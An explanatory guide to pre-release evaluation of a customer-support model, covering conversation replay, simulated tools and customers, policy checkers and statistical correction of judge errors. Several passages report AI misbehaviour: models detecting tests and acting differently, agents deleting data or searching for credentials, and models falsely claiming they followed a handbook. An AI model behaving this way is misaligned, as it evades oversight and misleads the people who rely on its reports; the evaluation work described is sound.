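The final 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers made the corrections after seeing the outcomes and say the result should not count as confirmation. The forecasts they made before GPT-5.4 reached any user did not clearly beat either alternative. Most of the evidence for the replay therefore comes from the two earlier releases, which they analysed in retrospect, and from an improved replay they finished after the GPT-5.4 release.

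The researchers deserve credit for letting anyone see this. The shop could do the same on a smaller scale by saving a dated note before release with its forecast for each subject, the scoring rules and the date it will check the results. Without that note, someone who later finds that version 13 fails 14% of the time can always think of a reason why the 10% forecast never applied.

### Where the errors came from

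A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the live system or because the conversations have changed. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after its release. The model and the conversations were the same as in real use, so any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the replay or from chance. They then isolated the effect of the conversations by comparing GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2-era conversations with its replies to GPT-5.4-era ones.

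The largest errors came mainly from the replay. With a perfectly faithful replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT users. They have since fixed this.

Before a release, any team can check how much the replay itself affects error rates by replaying the live version on its own logged conversations. Suppose a shop finds errors in 6% of the suggestions its live version made in the original conversations, but in 9% of those the same version makes during a replay. The extra 3 points must come from the replay, perhaps because the retriever searches a slightly different set of articles or the prompt carries the wrong date. If a candidate then makes errors in 10% of the replayed cases, it is 1 point worse than the live version. Comparing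 its 10% with the logged 6% would make it look 4 points worse.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), one of the safety reports that the company publishes with its models, compares replays of past conversations through the new model with replays through the old one, so that distortions common to both largely cancel out. Some distortions may still affect one model more than the other. For example, if the replay lacks a tool that only the new model uses, only the new model's results will be worse.

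The replay should also run any safeguards the shop uses outside the model, such as a filter that blocks suggestions containing a full card number. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that its replay tested the model without the surrounding safety layers, so the company expected fewer violations in real use than the replay predicted. The system card also reports that removing personal details from the conversations may have led the grader to see fabricated facts where there were none, and that this effect may have differed between the two models. This gives the shop another reason to keep its invented names and order numbers consistent.

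As for changes in the conversations, Williams and colleagues found that rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest shifts came with new models. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks make the comparison less clear. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing prefixes from the most recent traffic. A shop that releases a version just before the January returns might do better with traffic from the previous January.

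### Replies that depend on tools

Replay is harder when the model can look things up or take actions. The candidate must not act on live systems, or a test of refund handling would pay out real refunds. But its tools must still return realistic results, because its reply depends on them.

Williams and colleagues tried a solution on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A second language model played the part of the tools and wrote the result that each call would have returned. It had four aids:

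- the original conversation, so that an identical call could get an identical result, including any error message;
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
- access to network services that allowed reading but no changes.

To measure realism, they showed another model the real continuation of a task and a simulated one and asked which was real. With all four aids, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without them. A rate of 50% would mean that model could not tell the two apart, though it might still miss differences that change the candidate's behaviour. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the model that tested it, so a first attempt elsewhere would presumably do worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)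 reports a lower figure, 42.6%, from a similar test of the company's next major model.

The shop's task is easier than simulating a codebase. Most of version 13's calls are lookups whose answers are in the stored record. A refund call needs a stand-in that checks the request against the stored order, returns "refund accepted" or the proper refusal, and moves no money. A language model is useful only to simulate results for calls that the record does not cover. The team should mark those cases, because if the model invents a delivery date and version 13 repeats it, a reviewer cannot tell whether the reply was right.

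### Whether the model can recognise the test

Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and some behave better when they do. If version 13 handled refunds more carefully in a test than with real customers, the test would make it look safer to release than it is.

Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as evaluations. For standard tests, including well-known sets of coding and mathematics problems, the figure was about 99% to 100%. It seems to have recognised most of these by their exam-style wording and requests for a file with a particular name. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

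A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted, so the researchers also searched the models' reasoning for remarks about being evaluated for safety. Such remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, but in 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming.

The advantage shrinks when a language model simulates the tools. In the Codex replays, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76%. OpenAI repeated its main comparison using only the tasks in which neither model showed this awareness, and the result hardly changed. A support team can run the same check if it has access to the model's reasoning. It can also avoid obvious clues, such as naming every invented customer "Test User" or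 using 12345 as an order number.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish such forecasts but has had trouble checking them. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, forecast harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies and described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Two months later, the GPT-5.6 card stated that OpenAI could not fairly compare those forecasts with real rates because it had since changed the replay and scoring system too much. The company promised to prioritize these checks for later cards.

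The harassment figures show the size of the problem. The GPT-5.6 card forecast 8.6 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant difference from GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's rate under the new measurement was therefore presumably also near 9, but the earlier forecast for the same model was 56. Most of that drop must come from the change in measurement. A shop that rewrites its scoring criteria between versions will have the same problem, which it can fix by saving the replies and scoring the old ones again under the new criteria.

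OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. However, it predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful replies on mental health would fall about 40%. The test for these changes used a lenient threshold and didn't correct for the number of categories, so one of them could easily be due to chance. The replay itself had improved, with a median error of a factor of 1.2 when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations.

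The forecast in the GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, concerns Codex inside OpenAI. On 54,218 replayed tasks, a monitoring model flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Serious actions are those that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol. OpenAI advises against reading these figures as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, whose tasks differ from those of its employees. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists the replay method among the company's current ways of studying model behaviour.

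### Replaying other people's conversations

A company about to launch its first support assistant has no log to replay. Outside auditors similarly lack access to OpenAI's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tested a public substitute, WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the real ChatGPT rates.

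Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. WildChat predictions of which of two models would misbehave less in a given category were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions are useful to someone with no other evidence, but too inaccurate for most release decisions.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the trial to five OpenAI models and examined where it failed. Nearly all forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The errors were far larger in six categories related to tools and longer tasks, including false claims about tools and completed work. WildChat contains little of this kind of use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted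 of a single greeting.

Unfortunately, those are the categories a shop would care about most. Public chats contain no order records and nothing about the shop's returns policy. Replaying them might show that one model invents facts more often than another, which could help the shop choose a model for a first version. For anything more specific, a new shop would do better to replay the emails its human agents have already answered.

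### The customer answered the old reply

Even a perfectly faithful replay cannot show what the customer would have written to version 13, because the customer in the log was responding to version 12.

Suppose a customer wrote that a kettle had arrived cracked and asked for a refund. Version 12 requested the order number. The customer sent it, version 12 promised a £35 refund to the card within five days, and the customer wrote "Great, thanks." In the replay, version 13 finds the order in the customer's account and offers a choice of a refund or a new kettle. This first reply is better because the customer doesn't have to look for the order number.

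But the next message in the log is the customer's five-digit order number. If the team places it after version 13's reply, the customer seems to answer "refund or new kettle?" with an order number. Version 13 then has to guess or ask again, and a reviewer may mark the repeated question as a failure, although a real customer would have said "refund, please". The log would also still end with the customer saying "Great, thanks." even if version 13 had wrongly refused the refund.

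The team could instead keep version 12's question in the conversation and have version 13 generate only the reply to the order number. The dialogue then makes sense, and version 13 may handle it well. But version 13 does not ask for order numbers, so it will rarely face this situation once it is live. It will often have to answer customers who choose a new kettle, perhaps when the kettle is out of stock. The log contains no such customers because version 12 never offered the choice.

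*Ditch the Gold Standard* (2022), by Huihan Li, Tianyu Gao and colleagues, described this problem in systems that answer a series of questions about a text. The usual test gave each system the questions from a recorded conversation between two people, along with the correct answers to the earlier questions. When people talked to the systems directly, the conversations were very different from the recorded ones, and the systems ranked in a different order. Automatically rewriting recorded questions that no longer fitted the conversation brought the results closer to the human judgments. Rewriting could repair a question that says "he" after the system has named the wrong person, but it could not supply the kettle customer's choice.

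### Testing one reply at a time

The simplest remedy is to generate one reply per prefix and stop, as OpenAI does, so that no later customer message can contradict the new reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. But they were counting misbehaviour visible in a single reply, such as harassment or a false claim about a tool. Their finding is weak evidence about outcomes that depend on several turns, such as whether a customer eventually gets a refund or how many messages it takes.

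Some mismatch remains even when testing single replies, because a prefix that ends at the customer's third message contains two replies from the old version. The comparison between GPT-5.2-era and GPT-5.4-era conversations includes this effect, and the resulting error was at most a factor of 2.5. The shop can check for the effect by reporting the failure rate for opening messages separately. Those prefixes contain no earlier suggestions, so they are the same whichever version is live.

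One-reply tests therefore work well for finding errors of fact and policy, but they miss problems that span several messages, such as asking for the same photo three times, or promising a refund and denying it two messages later. They also don't measure the benefit of version 13 saving the customer a step.

### Simulated customers

A team can test whole conversations without involving real people by having a second language model play the customer. For the kettle case, the team would write a short brief from the log: the kettle is cracked, and the customer wants a refund, has the order number and will accept a replacement only if it comes this week. The simulated customer reads each of version 13's replies and responds from the brief, while the stored record supplies the lookup results. The conversation ends when the customer gets a result or gives up, or when it reaches a message limit.

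OpenAI uses simulated users to test replies on mental health, emotional dependence and self-harm. According to the GPT-5.5 card, this is more rigorous than testing with a fixed dialogue because the conversation develops in response to the model, which exposes problems that arise only in long exchanges. The graders check every model reply, not only the last. But the simulated users are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI warns in the Astra card that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test can therefore show that a failure is possible, but not how often customers will encounter it.

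If the shop wants a rate, its simulated customers must resemble its real ones, and they may not. A language model may well be more patient than someone whose parcel is late, and may write in full sentences, answer every question and never leave the conversation partway through. When the brief lacks a detail, it may invent one, such as an order number that matches nothing in the record. The candidate may also recognize that the customer is simulated. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity exercises in which other language models simulated all the tool results. According to the Astra card, the model often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute could not yet tell how much this affected the model's actions.

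The shop can check its simulated customers against the log before using them to test version 13. It runs version 12 with simulated customers who start from the same opening messages as the real ones, then compares the two sets of conversations. If 15% of real customers stopped replying before they had an answer and no simulated customer does, the simulation won't show when a version loses customers by asking too many questions. The team can also use OpenAI's realism test, in which a person or a model tries to pick out the real conversation from each pair. A mismatch is reason enough to fix the simulation first, but a match for version 12 doesn't guarantee that the simulation will be realistic for version 13, which may put customers in situations that the log never recorded.

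Until it passes that check, the simulation is better for finding faults than for estimating rates. With fifty simulated customers who all want a new kettle when none is in stock, the team would soon see whether version 13 handles the situation sensibly. The team could start each conversation from the same saved state, as the software for simulated conversations in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* does, so that they differ only in what the customer says next.

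### Trials with real customers

The shop has to send version 13's suggestions to some customers to learn how they respond, which is why a canary comes after the replay. A shadow run cannot show this because customers still see and answer version 12's replies. A canary is riskier than a replay because any mistakes affect customers. The two versions also serve different customers in a canary, rather than answering identical messages as they do in a replay, so chance differences between the groups can hide a small regression or create the appearance of one.

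A trial also produces conversations that the old log could not contain. Some customers will choose a new kettle, and a few will find that it is out of stock. The shop can turn these conversations into test cases for version 14, using prefixes that contain version 13's replies.

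## Scoring replies for accuracy and policy compliance

Version 13 had a failure rate of 10% in the replay, but that figure depends on what the shop counts as a failure. A reply can be false, leave out half the answer, or promise something the shop does not allow. A team needs different evidence to detect each of these problems.

### Accuracy and compliance as separate scores

Suppose a customer writes that a lamp arrived three weeks ago and asks whether it can go back and who pays the postage. A reviewer can ask six questions about the suggested reply:

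- Factual correctness: is every statement true, given the order record and the policy on that date?
- Support: do the retrieved articles and lookup results back each statement?
- Completeness: does the reply answer both parts of the question?
- Promises and actions: does it offer and do only what the shop allows?
- Disclosures: does it include what the shop must tell the customer, such as the cost of return postage?
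- Handover: does it pass the conversation to a human when it should, and only then?

Correctness and support are easy to confuse, but scoring them separately helps to locate faults, which many of the product teams that Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed could not do. When a reply is wrong but supported by a help article, the article may have a problem, such as outdated information. If the model guesses the right return period without finding an article, the problem may be in the retriever.

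A reply can also be accurate but break policy, or follow policy but be inaccurate. For example, a woman asks when her husband's parcel will arrive, and the reply gives the right day. If the shop discusses orders only with the account holder, that reply breaks policy. Another customer asks about returning a coat. The reply is polite, mentions the postage cost, and breaks no rule about promises or disclosures, but it gives the last day for returns as 2 March instead of 12 March. The customer may keep an unwanted coat because of this error.

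An average of the six scores would hide such cases. If 4% of replies are inaccurate and 4% break policy, the share with at least one of these faults could be from 4% to 8%, depending on the overlap. For the shop's 10% figure, a reply fails if it fails on any of the six scores, and the team should report the separate rates next to that figure. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 test tasks for business software, also reports results, steps taken and policy compliance separately.

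### One refund policy as a set of rules

A policy written for people is usually too loose to score against. Suppose the shop's refund policy reads: "Customers may return unused items within 30 days of delivery. We refund the original payment method. Refunds over £100 need a supervisor. Always explain postage costs, and never promise when the money will arrive." The team can split this into rules and choose a checker for each:

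| Rule | Evidence | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| The request came within 30 days of delivery | Order record, message date | Program |
| The refund goes to the original payment method | Tool call, order record | Program |
| Refunds on one order total no more than the customer paid | All refund calls for that order | Program |
| Above £100, a supervisor approves first | Order of the tool calls | Program |
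| The reply explains who pays the postage | Wording of the reply | Judge |
| The reply gives no date for the money | Wording of the reply | Judge |
| The item counts as unused | Customer's description or photo | Expert |
| The case deserves an exception | Whole conversation | Expert |

Programs cost little to run and give the same answer every time, so they should check everything they can verify against the stored data. They are poor at recognising meaning, however. A search for "within five days" would miss "you'll have it by the weekend", which a judge should recognise as a promise. Experts should decide cases where the policy leaves room for judgement, such as shoes worn once indoors. When they keep deciding such cases the same way, the team can add their decision to the judge's criteria.

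*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests customer-service agents in regulated fields such as banking and insurance, divides the work in a similar way. Programs check the order of events and the use of tools, and a judge checks the language. The researchers extracted 55 obligations from regulations, merged the duplicates, and wrote a "rule card" for each of the remaining 53. Each card records the rule's source, when it applies, the behaviour it requires, and the evidence that would show that behaviour. It is easy to forget to record when a rule applies, but without that information a judge may fail a reply about a late parcel for not explaining return postage.

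Translating the policy into rules can introduce mistakes. *PolicyGuard* (2026) used language models to write a checklist from a 167-line airline policy. Its developers compared all 48 items with the policy and found that the checklist repeatedly allowed three free bags for a group of passengers entitled to four. A judge that relied on it could fail correct replies. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls, screens its own rules for defects, such as conditions that contradict each other. With all the screening switched off, most of the rules it produced were defective. The shop can test its own rules with little effort by writing one reply that obeys each rule and one that breaks it, and confirming that the checker passes the first and fails the second.

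Some breaches appear only when the checker looks at the whole conversation. If the model grants three refunds of £40 on one order, each is below the £100 limit but the total is above it. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes this problem in automated workflows, where every step can pass its own check but the result can still break policy. The shop's policy is unclear about whether the limit applies to each refund or to the whole order, and the policy's owner, not the judge, should decide which is meant.

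The checker also needs the tool calls, because the model's account of them is unreliable. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests whether models follow a long company handbook while they work. In nearly every failed run, the model ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. In one run, the model looked up who had sent an approval, found that it was a junior analyst, and still treated the approval as coming from the finance controller. A judge that saw only the final report might well have passed that run.

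### Comparing a reply with the one the agent sent

The agent's logged reply is a weak standard, and measuring a suggestion's similarity to it automatically adds further errors. The oldest methods, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words and phrases. They were designed for translation and summaries, and Kumar M and colleagues note that they agree only weakly with human preferences in open-ended dialogue. "You can return the lamp until 12 March" and "You can't return the lamp until 12 March" share almost every word but give opposite answers. "Yes, that's fine, you have until the 12th" shares few words with the first sentence but gives the same answer.

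*Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation* (Ma, Shen et al., 2026) gives examples from Alibaba's cloud support. In one, a customer asked how to tell which tables the system had already synchronised. Three replies were valid: a question about the type of task, or a pointer to either of two console pages. The log contained only the question about the type of task, so a comparison with the log would have marked both pointers wrong.

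Newer similarity measures convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its subject and meaning. They are better at matching paraphrases but still poor at detecting contradictions. Ma and colleagues found a similarity of 0.74 between advice to restart a slow server and advice not to restart it yet. Two replies that both recommended a restart in different words also scored 0.74, so no pass mark could accept the second pair and reject the first.

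To reduce the problem, Ma and colleagues collected more acceptable replies for each of their 1,000 test questions. Language models wrote candidates, and two judges screened them, one for consistency with the expert's reply and one for usefulness. People then checked every addition to the test set and rejected 37 of the 614 replies the consistency judge had passed and 76 of the 474 the usefulness judge had passed. Usefulness was harder to judge because a useful reply may take a different approach from the expert's. The final test set had 1,975 acceptable replies in total.

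The choice of reference replies changed which system scored higher. Training on several valid replies instead of one raised the score against the larger collection from 0.429 to 0.441 but lowered the score against the logged replies from 0.357 to 0.347. Both differences are small, but a team that used only the log would have chosen the system trained on one.

### What staff acceptance measures

Another approach is to ask the people who would send the replies whether they would use them. Ma and colleagues took 1,000 random tickets from Alibaba's cloud support and had engineers say which suggestions they would accept, without knowing which system had written them:

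| System | Accepted |
|---|---|
| Small model, untrained for this work | 32.80% |
| The same model trained on expert examples | 35.51% |
| Much larger model with instructions only | 39.14% |
| Small model, fully tuned | 46.63% |

The gap of almost 14 points between the tuned and untrained versions of the small model is far too large to be chance. But the company was evaluating its own system, and some of the percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of tickets out of 1,000, so the exact count behind them is unclear.

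Acceptance measures whether an experienced person finds a draft good enough to use. It covers qualities that are hard to put into criteria, such as whether the reply should ask a question or propose a solution at that point in the conversation. It is also close to what a company pays for when it shows drafts to agents.

Acceptance by an agent does not measure whether a reply is true. The physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and a support agent can likewise accept a reply that confidently states last year's policy. Engineers also turned down more than half of the tuned system's replies, some of which were presumably correct but not what the engineer would have written. The study of that system was retrospective, so it also could not show whether the accepted replies would have solved the customers' problems.

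The shop can still track how often agents accept drafts, as long as it keeps that figure separate from the accuracy and compliance scores. If agents accept more of version 13's drafts but experts find more errors in them, the new model may simply write more persuasively.

### Checking the final state of a database

When a suggestion includes an action, a program can check the resulting data instead of the wording. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind, developed at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. One language model plays the customer, while the model under test has a written policy and tools that can change a database, for example by cancelling an order. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that a reference sequence of tool calls determines the correct result. After the conversation, a program compares the database with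 the one this sequence produces.

Comparing the final database with a reference result tests policy compliance indirectly. If a customer asks for a refund after 45 days and the limit is 30, the database should be unchanged, so a model that is persuaded to issue the refund fails. The wording of the replies hardly matters, although τ-bench also checks that the model gave the customer certain required information. The method depends on a correct reference result, and *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that small ambiguities in a policy or target can change the verdict.

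Yao and colleagues also measured consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that a model completes the same task in all of k attempts. If a model succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. Many customers will ask the shop for the same kind of refund, so a version that handles it correctly nine times in ten will still make errors regularly.

Later versions made the tasks more realistic. In τ²-bench (June 2025), the customer sometimes has to act too, such as by changing a phone setting. Sierra's τ³-Bench (March 2026) added a banking task in which the model must first find the policy that applies among 698 documents. Success is still measured by the database, not by how convincing the conversation sounds. The scores published at these launches are for models that newer ones have since replaced.

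The main weakness of a final-state check is that a model can reach the right result in a forbidden way. In one CXBench task, a customer disputes a bank transaction by phone, and the bank wants written confirmation. US rules then require the bank to tell the customer this and give the address for sending it. Two agents can file identical disputes even though only one gave this notice.

Yu and colleagues ran seven models on 120 tasks. The final state was correct in 69.3% of the 840 runs, but only 13.8% of runs also met every process requirement, so four out of five apparent successes involved at least one breach. This is not a rate of lawbreaking, because a single missed item failed a run, a judge did part of the scoring, and the experts who reviewed the rules were software engineers, not lawyers. Even if the true proportion were half as large, checking only the database would miss many breaches.

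NOMOS gives a smaller example from τ²-bench's airline tasks. NOMOS requires the customer to confirm before the model books a flight, and this rule would have blocked five of the six bookings in runs that had passed. Either the models skipped the confirmation or the rule was too strict, and the passing scores do not show which.

The shop can use a final-state check for refunds, cancellations and address changes. In a replay of single replies, the stand-in for the order system can record the calls that version 13 makes, and a program can compare them with the calls the policy allows. Most suggestions only give information and leave the database unchanged, so a judge has to score their wording.

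### How Nubank built its judges

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank built judges for an assistant that answers questions about card deliveries. Each judge checks one yes-or-no condition, such as whether the assistant collected a complete address before sending a replacement card.

The team made five sets of past conversations, one for each question. Three operations analysts labelled every conversation and explained their decisions in writing, and the majority label became the standard. The team used 40% of each set for training, 30% for choosing between versions of the judge's instructions, and 30% for the final test.

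A program called GEPA then rewrote the instructions automatically. In each round, a stronger model examined the judge's mistakes along with the analysts' explanations and proposed new wording, and the program kept the versions that did best. The judge itself was GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. These were the results:

| Question | Labelled cases | Test cases (about) | Always giving the commoner label | Starter instructions | Tuned instructions |
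|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to reissue a card | 888 | 266 | 51.11% | 77.78% | 82.00% |
| Address verification | 90 | 27 | 77.78% | 68.88% | 88.89% |
| Delivery data check | 816 | 245 | 56.62% | 58.07% | 73.01% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 74 | 51.11% | 74.00% | 76.89% |
| Completeness of the resolution | 90 | 27 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

Tuning expanded the address judge's instructions from about 12 lines to about 80. The starter instructions led the judge to fail conversations in which nobody needed a new card, and others in which the customer had just confirmed the address on file. With the tuned instructions, the judge first checks whether the customer needs a replacement, then whether the bank is sending a physical card, and then whether it is going to the same address. It looks at how the assistant collected the details only after those checks. The tuned instructions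 also define a complete address. A careful person could have written these rules by hand, but the analysts' explanations showed which cases needed them.

This judge's accuracy of 88.89% is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from 24 correct answers on only 27 test cases. The paper gives a confidence interval of plus or minus zero because the judge scored the same in all five repeated runs, but that interval only measures how much the judge varies on the same 27 conversations. A 95% interval that accounts for chance in which conversations were tested runs from roughly 72% to 96%. Giving every conversation the more common label would have got 21 right, three fewer than the tuned judge.

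The larger sets support firmer conclusions. The delivery-data judge improved by 15 points, which is well beyond chance with 245 cases, but it still disagreed with the analysts on more than a quarter of them. A newer model would probably do better. Nubank used its judges to drop weak versions before live tests, which requires less accuracy than measuring an exact failure rate.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

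Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If two reviewers each pass 90% of replies at random, they will agree 82% of the time without reading anything (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these reviewers agree on 85% of replies, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.17. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Gupta and colleagues treat values above 0.8 as high.

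The shop should calculate kappa between two experts before it tests a judge. If their kappa is only 0.4, the criteria are probably unclear, and the shop cannot expect a judge to match a standard that the experts do not share. Ma and colleagues' consistency judge agreed with 139 of 152 expert labels, with a kappa of 0.82.

Nubank reports kappas only for agreement between language models on the card-reissue question. With the starter instructions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had a kappa of 0.00 because GPT-4.1-mini gave every conversation the same label. A judge that did this would be right about half the time, which does not match the 77.78% in the accuracy table, so the two analyses must have differed somehow. After tuning, kappa rose to 0.745 for this pair and reached 0.950 for GPT-5 and o3.

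High agreement between models shows that the instructions are clear enough for different models to interpret them the same way, but not that the models are right. GPT-4.1-mini still disagreed with the analysts on 18% of the card-reissue cases after tuning, and other models following the same instructions may well make the same mistakes. If the shop's criteria gave the return period as 14 days instead of 30, good judges would agree almost perfectly and fail every correct reply about a return after 20 days.

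A judge's agreement with human labels on one task is also weak evidence of its agreement on another. Kumar M and colleagues report that the Lowe's judge scored 0.93 out of 1 against human labels when sorting conversations by topic. The judge also rates truthfulness, but they give no comparable score for that task.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Two numbers describe a judge that looks for policy breaches. Sensitivity is the share of real breaches that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean replies that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, so it wrongly flags 3% of clean replies. If 1% of replies really break policy, then out of 10,000 replies:

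- 100 are breaches, of which the judge flags 80;
- 9,900 are clean, of which the judge flags 297.

The judge flags 377 replies, which gives a breach rate of 3.8%, almost four times the true rate. About four in five flags are false, because clean replies so outnumber breaches that even a small error rate on them produces more flags than the real breaches do.

It also makes real changes look smaller. If a candidate doubles the breach rate from 1% to 2%, the flagged rate rises only from 3.8% to 4.5%.

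If the shop knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here this gives (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0077 / 0.77 = 1%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. The interval has to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates as well as in the flagged rate, because the shop can only estimate those error rates by having people label some replies that the judge has also scored.

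When breaches are rare, that uncertainty can be larger than the estimate itself. If the judge's specificity were really 98%, one point higher, the same flagged rate would mean that 2.3% of replies break policy instead of 1%. If it were one point lower, at 96%, the formula would give a negative number, which Lee and colleagues round up to zero. Sensitivity matters much less here. If it were 90% instead of 80%, the estimate would only fall from 1% to 0.9%. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample, seeing which error rate adds more uncertainty, and using the remaining labels to measure that rate. In this case the shop should mostly label clean replies.

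A simpler option is to have an expert read every reply the judge flags. In the shop's uniform sample of 1,200 conversations, that would be about 45 replies, which an expert can read in an afternoon. About 10 would be real breaches. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the breaches the judge missed, so the expert should also read a random sample of the unflagged replies. If 300 of them contain no breach, the true breach rate among unflagged replies is probably below 1%. The judge could still have missed up to 12 breaches, so it is much easier for the expert to confirm that breaches exist than to rule out further ones.

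### Combining a few expert labels with many judge labels

Newer methods skip the two error rates and measure directly how far the judge's average is from the experts'. Suppose experts label 300 of the 1,200 conversations, picked at random, and the judge scores all of them. Among the 300, the experts fail 9% and the judge fails 12%. Among the other 900, the judge fails 13%. The judge's results suggest that the 900 are slightly worse than the 300, so the estimate moves up:

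estimate = experts' rate + weight × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the labelled cases)

With a weight of 1, this gives 9% + (13% − 12%) = 10%. This is prediction-powered inference. A tuned version, PPI++, sets the weight to minimize uncertainty. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the experts', the weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the expert labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods with the Rogan-Gladen correction. They proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples, and their simulations agreed. Their formulas, with 300 expert labels, 900 other cases and the judge described above, give roughly these 95% margins of error:

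| Method | True rate 10% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±3.4 points | ±1.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±4.0 points | ±3.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | ±3.2 points | ±2.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned weight | ±2.6 points | ±1.1 points |

For common failures, the tuned method is worth using because the shop would need about 500 expert labels, instead of 300, to get the same precision from expert labels alone. When a breach occurs in only 1% of replies, the judge is still useful for finding cases, but it barely improves the experts' estimate of how often the breach occurs, and two of the methods make that estimate considerably worse.

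Lee and colleagues prefer the older Rogan-Gladen correction because it stays valid when the labelled cases differ from the rest, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both groups. Prediction-powered inference can be biased when the groups differ, for example if experts label mostly refund questions. The shop can avoid this problem by choosing the labelled cases at random within refunds and within everything else, making a separate estimate for each category, and weighting the estimates by each category's share of traffic.

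### Judges that favour one version

Scoring is harder when the shop compares two versions, because a judge's mistakes may not affect both equally. Gupta and colleagues list several known biases. Judges tend to favour longer replies and text written by the same model as themselves. When they see two replies side by side, the order can affect their choice. Small changes in the wording of the criteria can also change the result.

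Ma and colleagues found a clear case of the bias toward long replies. A customer who had seen warnings about a database "migration" asked whether the database would move, but didn't say which database it was. The right response was to ask for its identifier. The judge gave 0.60 to a short reply that asked for it and 0.82 to a long, authoritative explanation that didn't. A cheaper scoring model gave a higher score to a different wrong answer.

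If version 13's new model writes longer replies than version 12, such a judge could make version 13 look better when it is not. To limit this, the team can use a judge from a different model family than either version, score each reply on its own, and ask about specific points instead of overall quality. If the team does compare replies side by side, it can ask the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only when both answers agree. It can also check whether the judge makes more errors on longer replies.

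None of this guarantees that a judge has the same error rates for both models, and assuming it does can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that false gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49), because the judge was far worse at grading Gemma than Qwen.

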